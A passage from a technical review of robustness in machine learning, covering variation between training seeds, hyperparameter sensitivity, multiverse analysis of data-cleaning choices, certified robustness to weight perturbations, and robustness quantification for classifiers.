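Four independent sources of this size would together give about 0.47 points, not 0.26. To explain this, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that has the same effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, the accuracies were 0.18 points apart after one pass through the training data and 10.42 points apart after three. At the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Any random choice that alters the weights at all seems to set off this divergence, so adding a second one makes little difference.

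When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a linear model's starting weights, however, no prediction on the test set changed. The loss of such a model is convex, so training ends near the same lowest point wherever it starts. Adding a single hidden layer brought back a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

Two networks trained with different random choices also gave different labels to 10.7% of the test photographs, even though their accuracies were usually within half a percentage point of each other. Accuracy can therefore be robust to the seed even when individual predictions are not. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which several models have nearly equal accuracy but give different predictions for the same cases.

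*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in a language model with 300 million parameters. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and its standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them mean little, but if the two effects were independent, the figure for both together would have been about 0.0105.

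### Repeated training of language models

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text. Van der Wal and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each. Every run used the same training text but a different seed, which changed the starting weights and the order of the text. They concluded that language modelling is "largely stable", with generally similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests across seeds.

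There were two exceptions, both among the ten models with 410 million parameters. The loss of these two models suddenly jumped during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment provides little information about how often such models fail. It is a little worrying that both failures occurred at the largest size. Stopping bad runs early would have saved some computation, but van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

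They also compared the models' individual answers, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two tests where all the models did better than chance, κ between models with different seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

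Experiments with larger models have given mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used models with 1.3 billion parameters and eight seeds, and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly even when only the starting weights changed, though accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training briefly on artificial sequences improves a language model that later trains on ordinary text. Three models with 3 billion parameters, trained without the artificial sequences, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests, and adding the sequences raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a separate grammar test, however, the models trained without the sequences differed by 1.6 points, and the measured effect of adding them ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

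Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what is measured. An average over many tests varies less than the score on a single test, because lucky and unlucky scores partly cancel out. A claim that pretraining is stable therefore has to specify whether it concerns the average, each test or each answer.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek. For weeks they attributed disappointing scores to the training data and built five more data sets. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds:

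| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the seed moved the overall score by 7.7 points, more than any difference the researchers had been trying to explain. The language of the reasoning, which the fine-tuning was meant to control, did not change, so the process was robust to the seed for language but not for overall score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read the middle run as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, but three runs are too few to tell how often such failures happen.

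### The cost of enough runs

If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the number of runs that each of two methods needs to reveal a difference Δ is roughly

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the Greek models' σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos lacked the resources for either number of runs. For the CIFAR-10 networks in Jordan's experiment, with σ = 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes 48 runs per method.

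Showing that two methods are equally good is harder, because a comparison may find no significant difference only because it had too few runs. Knopov and Shvai therefore choose in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, and call two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of one point, an 80% chance of showing that two identical methods are equivalent requires 33 runs of each method for the CIFAR-10 networks, 5 for the second BERT test and 636 for the third. An earlier experiment of Knopov's compared two methods with two runs each and could not confirm that they were equivalent. The later calculation showed that its chance of doing so was about 3%.

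Small pilot studies are unreliable for estimating how many runs are needed. Knopov and Shvai drew random pilots of five runs per method from the 1,000 networks, and two-thirds of these pilots led to an experiment that was too small, partly because they usually missed the worst seeds.

Results from three seeds can also suggest patterns that aren't there. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of methods for estimating a model's error, found that several patterns in its three-seed results disappeared or reversed with 100 seeds.

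Bouthillier and colleagues calculated the cost of measuring variation properly, which means repeating the hyperparameter search for every result. A hundred results took 1,070 hours of computing. A cheaper procedure searches once, keeps the chosen settings and repeats only the rest of the process, which took 21 hours. Its weakness is that all the results depend on the same search, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If V is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between two of them, the variance of the average of k results is

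V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.1, the average of a hundred results is about as reliable as the average of nine independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, which was the predominant practice, averaging even a large number of runs was at most about as reliable as averaging two complete repetitions. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the equivalent number of complete repetitions ranged from 2 to 100, depending on the task. Varying more things at once made the average more reliable without extra computation, because the results were less correlated.

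Even the procedure that needs less compute is usually impractical for large models. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web pages for language-model training, measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. Five seeds were enough at that size, because the worst run with the new cleaning method scored higher than the best run with the old one. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise limited themselves to 410 million parameters because of the compute required. Researchers therefore have to assume that the spread between seeds in small models predicts the spread in large ones, and the two bad runs at 410 million parameters are a reason to doubt this.

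### Hyperparameters at fixed settings and after retuning

Seeds are interchangeable, but teams usually choose a learning rate deliberately. When something about the task changes, a team can measure accuracy with its old hyperparameters or after searching for new ones, and these are two different measures.

Accuracy at fixed settings is the accuracy under do(λ = λ′), with no new search. Researchers often plot it as a sensitivity curve, with the hyperparameter on the horizontal axis. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends looking at the curve's shape. If performance is nearly flat over a wide range, the algorithm is insensitive, and if it changes greatly within a narrow range, a good value may be hard to choose. The threshold classifier's curve is flat at 100% when a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls in steps on either side.

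Accuracy after retuning is the accuracy with the best settings that a search can find for the task at hand. *Tunability* (2018) defines an algorithm's tunability on a data set as the gain from such a search:

tunability = error at the reference settings − error at the best settings for this data set

The reference settings can be the software's defaults or the settings that do best on average over many data sets. Researchers can also measure the tunability of a single hyperparameter by tuning only that one and keeping the others at their defaults.

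The gain from tuning hyperparameters varies greatly. *High Per Parameter* (2022) compared default and tuned settings in almost 29 million training runs and found that the median gain was small for most classifiers. On some data sets, however, the defaults performed very badly and tuning helped a great deal. The typical gain is therefore a poor guide to the risk of keeping the defaults.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity across several tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error with rewards. Their measure is

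sensitivity = (average score with the best settings for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

They first rescale the scores so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the average. Accuracy is already on a common scale, so the measure can be applied to the threshold classifier without rescaling. Suppose the classifier is used at two sites, with the same training points for both. The first site has the ten test objects. The second is the site from the earlier example of a distribution shift, where two class 0 objects, at 5.2 and 5.6, lie above the usual threshold and class 1 starts at 6. A rival method is an experienced technician's rule of thumb, which assigns class 1 to everything from a fixed cut-off of 5.4 upwards.

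| Method | First site | Second site | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold classifier, a = 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Threshold classifier, a = 0.6 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Threshold classifier, a = 0.7 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Threshold classifier, best a for each site | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Technician's rule | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The technician's rule is better by five points at the default of a = 0.5, but the threshold classifier is better by five points after retuning at each site. If both sites must use the same value of a, the methods tie, and at a = 0.6 they are the same classifier. The threshold classifier's sensitivity is 100 − 95 = 5 points, while the technician's rule has none because it has nothing to tune.

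Which comparison matters depends on whether the user can retune the model. A hospital with no labelled cases of its own can't, so it needs the accuracy at fixed settings. A laboratory that runs a search for every new data set can reasonably ignore that figure if it has enough validation data to find the best settings, an assumption made in the table.

The ranking also reverses in practice. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. It tested 100 settings of each optimiser on nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. The score measured training speed rather than accuracy, dividing the time allowed for a task by the time the optimiser took to reach a target level of quality.

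| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the best single setting for all nine tasks | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.786 |
| Score with the best setting for each task | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.279 |
| First score as a share of the second | 65.5% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Settings with an average score of 0.2 or less | 70% | 71% | 1% |

NAdamW is faster than Muon when a single setting has to serve all nine tasks, but Muon is faster when a team can tune it for each task. The last two rows measure different kinds of robustness. NAdamW loses the smallest share of its speed when all tasks share a setting, but most of its settings are bad, so a team has to search for the good one. Nearly every DiLoCo setting is usable, though none is as fast as NAdamW's best. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that DiLoCo was the best choice for a team that could try up to five settings, and that NAdamW and Muon overtook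 it when the team could try more.

The sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues would not capture the difference in the last row, because an algorithm that works only at one exact setting has zero sensitivity if that setting is the best for every task. A sensitivity curve shows this problem directly, but only for one or two hyperparameters at a time. The share of bad settings covers many hyperparameters, but it depends on the range the researchers sampled, so widening that range to include absurd learning rates would make any optimiser look fragile.

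Retuning can also hide where an improvement comes from. Adkins and colleagues tested several ways of rescaling the quantities inside PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in more than 4.3 million runs. Some researchers had recommended such rescaling to make tuning easier. But the versions that performed better after tuning were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, so at least part of their advantage depended on tuning for each task. Tuned scores alone don't reveal this, and a poorly chosen search range can even reverse the ranking of two methods.

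### Data preparation and multiverse analysis

Before training a classifier, someone has to decide how to handle missing values, contradictory records and unusual cases. These decisions often have no correct answer, and no search can find the best one, because the decisions also affect the data used to evaluate the classifier.

Suppose the raw training data contain a seventh record, a class 0 object that measures 5, with a note that the instrument may have slipped. The team could keep the record, drop it, or replace the reading with the average of the other class 0 points, which is 2. It also has to choose a value for a. Multiverse analysis means listing the reasonable options for each decision, running every combination and reporting all the results.

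| Doubtful record | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Drop it | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Replace the reading with 2 | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Running all the combinations can reveal effects that changing one decision at a time would miss. If a team starts by dropping the record and using a = 0.5, any single change either lowers accuracy to 90% or leaves it at 100%. Accuracy falls to 80% only if the team both keeps the record and uses a = 0.7.

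The method comes from psychology, where researchers worried that a published result might depend on which of many defensible ways they chose to analyse the data. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, mention two related methods: specification curves, which display the results of many analyses side by side, and many-analysts projects, in which several teams independently analyse the same data. All three methods apply Yu and Kumbier's stability principle. The amount of computation is again a problem, since ten decisions with three options each make 59,049 combinations, even without repeating any run with a second seed.

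Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They combined decisions about building the model with decisions about evaluating it, and scored how fairly the model treated different groups under each combination. Evaluation decisions alone could give the same model very different fairness scores, so someone could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favourable way to test it. A multiverse analysis of robustness can therefore mix variation in the model with variation in how it is measured.

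The same mixture affects a case study by Rewolinski and Yu, who compared what 19 graduate students did with one medical data set. It recorded 125 variables for each of more than 43,000 children with head injuries. The purpose was to decide which children need a CT scan, which detects serious brain injuries but exposes the child to radiation. Many records had gaps or contradictions, such as a total on a scale of consciousness that did not equal the sum of its three parts. All the students had the same documentation and advice from a specialist in children's emergency medicine, but some removed nearly a third of the children and others kept less than a fifth of the variables.

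Rewolinski and Yu first applied one published decision rule to all 19 versions of the data. The rule recommends a scan if a child shows any of a few signs, such as an altered mental state. Its false negative rate, which reflects how often it recommends no scan for a child who has a serious injury, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. They also made 100 bootstrap versions of each student's data. The variance between students was larger than the variance between the bootstrap versions of any one student's data, partly because of a few extreme results. The usual statistical error bars would have left out at least half of the uncertainty.

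The first experiment changed only the children on whom the researchers tested the classifier. In a second experiment, Rewolinski and Yu trained a new model on 70% of each student's data and tested it on the rest. The false negative rates again varied widely. The middle half of the students' results covered a wider range than the middle half of the bootstrap results for 14 of the 19 data sets. Because both the training data and the test data changed, a higher rate could mean that a student's choices produced a worse model or left harder cases in the test data. To isolate the effect on the model, the researchers would have had to test all 19 models on the same children, and someone would still have had to decide how to clean those children's data.

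### Which combinations count

The multiverse's domain is the list of reasonable options, and the analyst who writes that list can influence the result, as with any other domain. In the small example, leaving out the option to keep the doubtful record would have narrowed the range from 80–100% to 90–100%, while adding a careless option, such as a = 0, would have widened it.

One way to limit this freedom is to discard models that predict poorly, as Yu and Kumbier do. This works for hyperparameters, because all the candidates are tested on the same validation data. It works less well for data cleaning, because a team that filtered by accuracy would keep the choices that made the test easier by dropping hard cases.

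Zhan and colleagues propose that whole research fields define which data-processing procedures are admissible, test them under different measurement conditions and pass the remaining uncertainty on to users of the data. They argue that published data sets usually come with a description of the processing used, but not of equally defensible alternatives. Multiverse studies show how much the choice matters in one study, they say, but rarely produce rules that later researchers can use. In their own test on recordings of brain activity, only about four in a million procedures (0.0004%) met the requirement that results stay stable across data sets. A procedure can meet that requirement by making the same mistake everywhere, but a field's rules would at least be public and hard to adjust for a single paper.

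Even with an agreed list of options, the team must still decide how to count the combinations. The nine combinations in the example have an average accuracy of 91.1%, and two of them, or 22%, reach 100%. But dropping the record and replacing its reading with 2 always produce the same classifier. If the team treats them as one option, there are six combinations, the average is 90% and the share that reaches 100% is 17%. If it instead keeps them separate and adds a fourth option, replacing the reading with the median of the other class 0 points, which is also 2, the share rises to 25%. The team can change these percentages just by dividing its options more finely, without changing the data or the classifier. The percentages are not probabilities, and a statement such as "90% of analyses gave at least 90% accuracy" has no clear meaning unless it is clear what each analysis represents.

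The range from 80% to 100% doesn't have this problem, because duplicates never change the lowest or highest result. It also fits the general definition of robustness, which depends only on the worst change. But one bad option can determine the range, so the table of individual results is more useful than either summary. A reader who rejects the option of keeping the record can ignore that row.

Counting each analysis once makes sense when the analyses are a sample of what people do in practice. In the student data, each version is one person's work, so the spread estimates how much the result would change if someone else had cleaned the data. That estimate applies only to people like those in the sample. Only 19 of the 57 students on the course agreed to share their work, and experienced clinical analysts might differ from one another less than the students did, or just as much.

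## Changing the parameters of a trained model

The changes in the last section happen before training ends, but a model's parameters can also change afterwards. Engineers often round them to fewer digits, which is called quantisation, so that the model fits on a phone or runs faster. A hardware fault can flip one of the bits that store a parameter, and attackers can cause such faults deliberately. Further training on new data also changes the parameters. Quantisation and bit flips take little compute to study because they require no further training.

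### One change for all cases, or one for each

Let f_θ be the classifier with parameters θ. Its accuracy under the worst parameter change of size ε is

min over θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ε of accuracy(f_θ′, T)

where ‖θ′ − θ‖ is usually the largest change to any single parameter. The average-case version replaces the minimum with the average accuracy over random changes of that size.

For the threshold classifier, θ is the number t = 5. As with a missing training point, the classifier mislabels the object at 4.6 if t moves to 4.5, and the object at 5.4 if t moves to 5.5. No value of t from 4.5 to 5.5 causes both errors, so at least 9 of the 10 objects keep their correct labels.

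A second worst-case definition allows a different parameter change for each test case. It counts a case as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly for every θ′ within ε of θ. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) defines risk this way. The objects at 4.6 and 5.4 both fail under this definition, so the classifier scores 8 out of 10, the same as its robust accuracy for changed inputs.

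| Change in t of up to 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One change for all objects, worst case | 90% |
| A separate change for each object, worst case | 80% |
| One random change for all objects, average | 98% |
| A separate random change for each object, average | 98% |

The averages are equal because averaging over objects and averaging over changes can happen in either order. The order does matter for a minimum. Choosing the worst change separately for each object does at least as much damage as choosing one shared change, because the separate choices could all be that same change. The random versions also differ in how much accuracy varies. One shared random change lowers accuracy to 90% with probability 0.2 and never below that, whereas separate random changes lower it to 80% with probability 0.01.

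The first definition suits rounding, which changes the weights once for all inputs, while the second suits an attacker who can alter the weights in memory again before each input.

A limit on how far parameters move fits rounding better than it fits the other disturbances. In binary, 5 is 101, and flipping one of its three bits changes the threshold to 4, 7 or 1, which gives an accuracy of 80%, 80% or 50% respectively. The natural domain for a memory fault is therefore the set of single-bit flips, not a range around 5. Further training can also move parameters a long way. One new training example of class 0 at 4.8 would move the midpoint from 5 to 5.9.

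### Certificates for changed weights

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, extended robustness certificates from changes in inputs to changes in weights. They hold an input fixed and consider all weights within ε of the trained ones. If the correct class still has the highest score for all of these weights, the prediction is certified at ε. They aim to find the largest such ε for each input.

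A two-layer version of the threshold classifier shows how this works. Let the score be

F(x) = v · max(0, w · x) − 5

with w = v = 1, and let the classifier assign class 1 when F(x) ≥ 0. For positive x this is the same as a threshold of 5. If w can change by up to ε, then at x = 4.6 the score can rise to 4.6 + 4.6ε − 5. This stays negative as long as ε is below 0.087, so 0.087 is the certified limit for that object. At x = 5.4 the limit is 0.074.

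In a larger network, each neuron passes on a range of possible values. Weng and colleagues enclose each neuron's response between two straight lines, carry these bounds forward to the output, and search for the largest ε at which the bounds guarantee that the correct class still has the highest score. Because the lines are looser than the real response, this ε is a lower limit on how much the parameters can safely change.

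They compared these limits with an attack that alters the weights of one layer to make the network misclassify chosen images without changing how it classifies others. The network had ten layers and classified handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy, which fell to about 94% after the attack.

| Layer changed | Certified safe change per weight | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
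| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

Weng and colleagues interpret the pattern as showing that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack figures support this only weakly, since they fall by less than half between layer 10 and layer 7, while the certified limit falls about 4,000-fold. Most of the fall in the certified limit probably comes from the bounds loosening with each layer they pass through, which the paper also mentions.

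A formula by Tsai and colleagues explains why such bounds loosen so quickly. The margin is the gap between the scores of two classes. If each weight in one layer changes by up to ε, the margin changes by at most

ε · (sum of the layer's input values) · (product of the sizes of all later layers)

where a middle layer's size is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one of its neurons. In the two-layer example with ε = 0.1, changing w at x = 4.6 can move the score by 0.1 × 4.6 × 1 = 0.46, which is more than the 0.4 that separates the object from the threshold. If three later layers each have size 10, the effect of the change can grow a thousandfold.

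These limits are very strict compared with actual rounding. The 8-bit scheme that Weng and colleagues use rounds weights between −1 and 1 to multiples of 1/64, so no weight moves by more than 0.0078. This is just within the certified limit for the last layer of the digit network, but about 26 times the limit for the layer before it. With 4 bits, a weight can move by 0.125. Rounding errors mostly cancel, as random noise on pixels does, but a certificate must cover the case where they all push in the same direction.

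The certificates were still useful as a guide. Weng and colleagues rounded the weights of an eight-layer network that reads house numbers, keeping each weight within a typical certified distance of its original value. Test accuracy was around ten percentage points higher than without this restriction and close to that of the unrounded network. In a six-layer network rounded to 6 bits, accuracy was 83% when the allowed distance equalled the largest certified limit among the sampled images. It fell to 82.7, 78.6 and 76.1% when the distance was 2, 5 and 10 times as large. The restriction does not guarantee the predictions for the many images whose certified limits are smaller than the chosen distance.

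Tsai and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a penalty for the worst-case loss of margin and another for large weights. They tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits. When they attacked the weights at a range of strengths, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength was about twice as large for the best network as for a normally trained one. When they rounded the weights to 2 bits, the best network's accuracy fell about a third as much as the normally trained network's. Simply training on weights that an attack had altered, the counterpart of adversarial training, was not effective.

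### Shifting every input is a change of parameters

The first layer of a neural network usually multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of numbers b, called biases. If every input shifts by the same amount d, then

W(x + d) + b = Wx + (b + Wd)

The later layers receive the same numbers whether the inputs shift by d or the biases change by Wd, so each case gets the same label either way. For the threshold classifier, W = 1 and b = −t, so shifting all readings by the same amount has the same effect as moving the threshold the other way.

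Conversely, a change c in the biases matches a shift of the inputs only if some shift d satisfies Wd = c, that is, if c is in the range of W. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to everything between 5 and 9.5, and its first layer computes x − 5 and x − 9.5. Shifting the inputs moves both thresholds by the same amount, so no shift can match a bias change that moves only one of them. A first layer with 128 neurons and 3,072 inputs usually has no such restriction, because it has many more inputs than biases. However, the matching shift may be large or may produce something that isn't a valid image.

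Changing the weights has an effect that depends on the input. If W becomes W + E, the first layer computes Wx + b + Ex, and the extra term Ex is different for every x. For one particular x, an attacker can choose

E = (Wd)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

where xᵀ is x written as a row and ‖x‖ is its length. This makes Ex equal to Wd, so the weight change has exactly the effect of shifting that input by d. Someone who may choose a new E for each case can therefore imitate a separate shift of each input, provided the allowed weight changes are large enough. A single E chosen for all cases generally can't. Attacks on inputs and attacks on weights thus differ less in which numbers they alter than in whether the attacker chooses again for each case. Some theories put both kinds of change in one system, as Katende (2025) does in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, where a single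 state contains the network's parameters and its internal representations of the input.

### Networks that compute the same function

Distance between parameters is a doubtful measure because very different parameters can give the same classifier. In the two-layer example, multiplying w by 100 and dividing v by 100 changes nothing in the output, since

0.01 · max(0, 100x) = max(0, x)

However, rescaling changes the certified limits. At x = 4.6 the original network tolerates a change of 0.087 in either weight, while the rescaled network tolerates 8.7 in w but only 0.00087 in v. If either weight may change by up to 0.1, the original network's worst accuracy on the ten objects is 90%. The rescaled network's is 50%, because raising v from 0.01 to 0.11 puts every object in class 1. Rescaling can therefore make a network look fragile, or make one of its layers look robust, without changing any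 prediction. It works in any network whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, which is a very common design.

One fix is to measure each change relative to the weight's size. If each weight may change by up to 10%, one at a time, both versions of the example have a worst accuracy of 90%. But a weight of zero then can't change, although a hardware fault could easily change it. A less strict version makes the allowed change relative to the size of the whole layer's weights. This works with the formula of Tsai and colleagues, which has a separate limit for each layer. Another fix is to rescale every network to a standard form, for example with equally large layers, before measuring its robustness.

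The objection is weaker when the size of the disturbance doesn't depend on the weights. If a chip adds noise of a fixed size to every stored number, the rescaled network will make more errors on that chip. Rounding is closer to the relative measure, because Weng and colleagues choose the rounding step separately for each layer, so a layer with larger weights can have larger steps. Absolute distance is therefore a reasonable way to define the domain for a particular device, but it doesn't measure a property of the function f.

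A more radical fix is to ignore the weights and measure how much the classifier's output has changed. For classifiers that output probabilities, this means measuring the distance between probability distributions.

### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Robustness quantification, which Detavernier and De Bock proposed in 2025, takes this approach. It builds on 2014 work by De Bock, Cassio de Campos and Alessandro Antonucci, who searched for the largest change to a probabilistic model's parameters that leaves its answer the same.

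The method was first designed for generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(y, x) for every combination of class y and features x, and predict the class for which it is highest. Detavernier and De Bock mix this learned distribution with an arbitrary one:

p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · q, where q can be any distribution

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of q changes the predicted class. The most harmful q puts all its probability on the observed features together with the second most likely class. If Δ is the difference between the two highest joint probabilities at x, the prediction changes when ε ≥ (1 − ε)Δ, so

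robustness(x) = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose an instrument shows "low", "high" or an error code, and a classifier has learned these joint probabilities:

| Reading | Class 0 | Class 1 | Prediction | Probability of predicted class, given the reading | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 | 90% | 0.24 |
| high | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 | 80% | 0.25 |
| error code | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 | 90% | 0.04 |

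The classifier is equally confident about a low reading and an error code, but its prediction for the error code is about six times less robust. If 4% of all cases were really error codes in class 1, that prediction would change. The error code is rare, so its 90% conditional probability is based on few training cases, which the probability alone does not show.

Like Weng and colleagues, Detavernier and De Bock report the largest change that leaves the prediction the same, instead of testing the prediction against a fixed domain. They see this as an advantage because nobody has to choose the right ε. However, part of the choice of domain remains, because someone still has to decide what kind of neighbourhood to grow around p.

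Their second measure, which is local, applies to the naive Bayes classifier. This classifier stores the probability of each class and the probability of each feature value within a class, and multiplies them. The local measure mixes each stored table with a separate arbitrary distribution, instead of mixing the joint distribution with q, so it literally perturbs the model's parameters. The rescaling problem doesn't arise, because each table has to add up to 1.

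Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extended the idea to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, including neural networks. They compare two distributions by their odds, meaning the ratio between the probabilities of any two events. With p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely class, given the features, robustness is

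(p₁ − p₂) / p₁

The three measures rank the same predictions differently:

| Measure | low | high | error code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing the joint distribution | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mixing each stored table | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Odds | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The odds measure does not distinguish the low reading from the error code. With only two classes, it ranks predictions exactly as ordinary confidence does, because p₂ is 1 − p₁. It adds information only with three or more classes, where a prediction with a probability of 30% can have a robustness of 0.9 if no other class has more than 3%. Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure can favour overconfident classifiers, and they recommend correcting the probabilities before using it.

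They also prove that if the distance between the learned distribution and the true one is smaller than the robustness of a prediction, both distributions predict the same class. That distance is unknown, so only experiments can show whether robust predictions are more often correct.

### Comparison with uncertainty measures

The experiments rank test cases from least to most reliable according to some measure. They then remove the cases one by one, starting with the least reliable, and compute the accuracy on the rest. A good measure ranks the wrong predictions as least reliable. The score is the average accuracy over all stages of removal.

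The competing measures estimate uncertainty. Some use only the classifier's probabilities, such as 1 minus the highest probability. Others compute a score from ten classifiers trained on bootstrap versions of the training data, using the spread of their probabilities, or how far they disagree.

Detavernier and De Bock first used artificial data with three classes and four features. The training sets had only 25, 50 or 100 cases, and in some experiments they came from a different distribution than the test data. The uncertainty measures performed clearly worse as the training sets shrank or the distribution shift grew. The performance of the robustness measures fell much less and varied less between training sets. With 100 cases and no shift, the two kinds of measure performed about equally well.

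Results on real data were less clear. The first comparison, *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025), found that neither robustness measures nor uncertainty measures were consistently better. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) then compared two robustness and six uncertainty measures on 14 public data sets, using naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability distribution. The hardest test used only 50 training cases, and each feature value in them had a 20% chance of being replaced with a wrong one.

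| | Naive Bayes, full training data | Generative forest, full training data | Naive Bayes, 50 altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets on which the local measure scored best | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Average score of the local measure | 88.7% | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| Highest average score of any uncertainty measure | 89.6% | 88.6% | 83.4% |

Detavernier and De Bock emphasise the first row, where the local measure is ahead more often when there is little data and it has been altered. The averages for naive Bayes move in the same direction, but the differences are about one point either way. Counting wins also slightly favours the local measure, because the six uncertainty measures split the remaining data sets. With the full training data, at least one uncertainty measure beat it on 8 of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes.

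The measure that mixes the whole joint distribution did worse. On census data used to predict income, it scored 74.7% with naive Bayes, compared with 91.9% for plain confidence. It combines how clear a prediction is with how common the case is, which helped with the error code but can rank rare, easy cases at the bottom.

Combining the two kinds of measure often worked better than using either alone. The researchers took a weighted average of each case's two ranks and learned the weight from the training data. For generative forests, the learned weight was often 0 or 1, so the combination used only one of the rankings. They suspect overfitting, because the best weight on the test data was usually between 0 and 1.

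Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, replaced the mixing with two other ways of limiting changes to the stored probabilities. On 11 data sets, the three local measures scored between 87.7 and 88.4% for naive Bayes, compared with 88.2% for the best uncertainty measure. For generative forests they scored between 87.8 and 88.0%, compared with 87.7% for the best uncertainty measure and 84.2% for plain confidence. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, because the order depends on the classifier and on how many cases the user is willing to reject. When 90% of the cases were rejected, the best measure for forests was based on disagreement between retrained classifiers. It gave 91.7% accuracy on the remaining cases, compared with at most 90.5% for the robustness measures. The main practical advantage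 of the robustness measures is that they need only the finished classifier, while the disagreement measure requires ten more training runs.

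## How the two kinds of robustness come apart

Robustness to changed inputs does not guarantee stable results under retraining, or the reverse, and even stable accuracy does not guarantee stable labels. A team therefore cannot save computing by measuring one kind of robustness and inferring the other. Detavernier and De Bock's robustness measures need one finished classifier, while measuring disagreement takes ten.

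### Equal accuracy, different labels

Suppose one training run puts the threshold at 4.5 and another puts it at 5.5. The first classifier mislabels the object at 4.6 and the second mislabels the one at 5.4, so both have an accuracy of 90%. A report that gave only accuracies would show no variation between the runs, but the classifiers disagree on two of the ten objects, whose labels depend on which run the team keeps.

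This is a case of predictive multiplicity, for which Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures. They start from a baseline classifier f₀, normally the one with the lowest error, and an error tolerance τ. The near-equal set N contains every classifier of the same type whose error rate is at most τ higher:

N = all f with error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + τ

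ambiguity = share of cases that at least one f in N labels differently from f₀

discrepancy = largest share of cases that any single f in N labels differently from f₀

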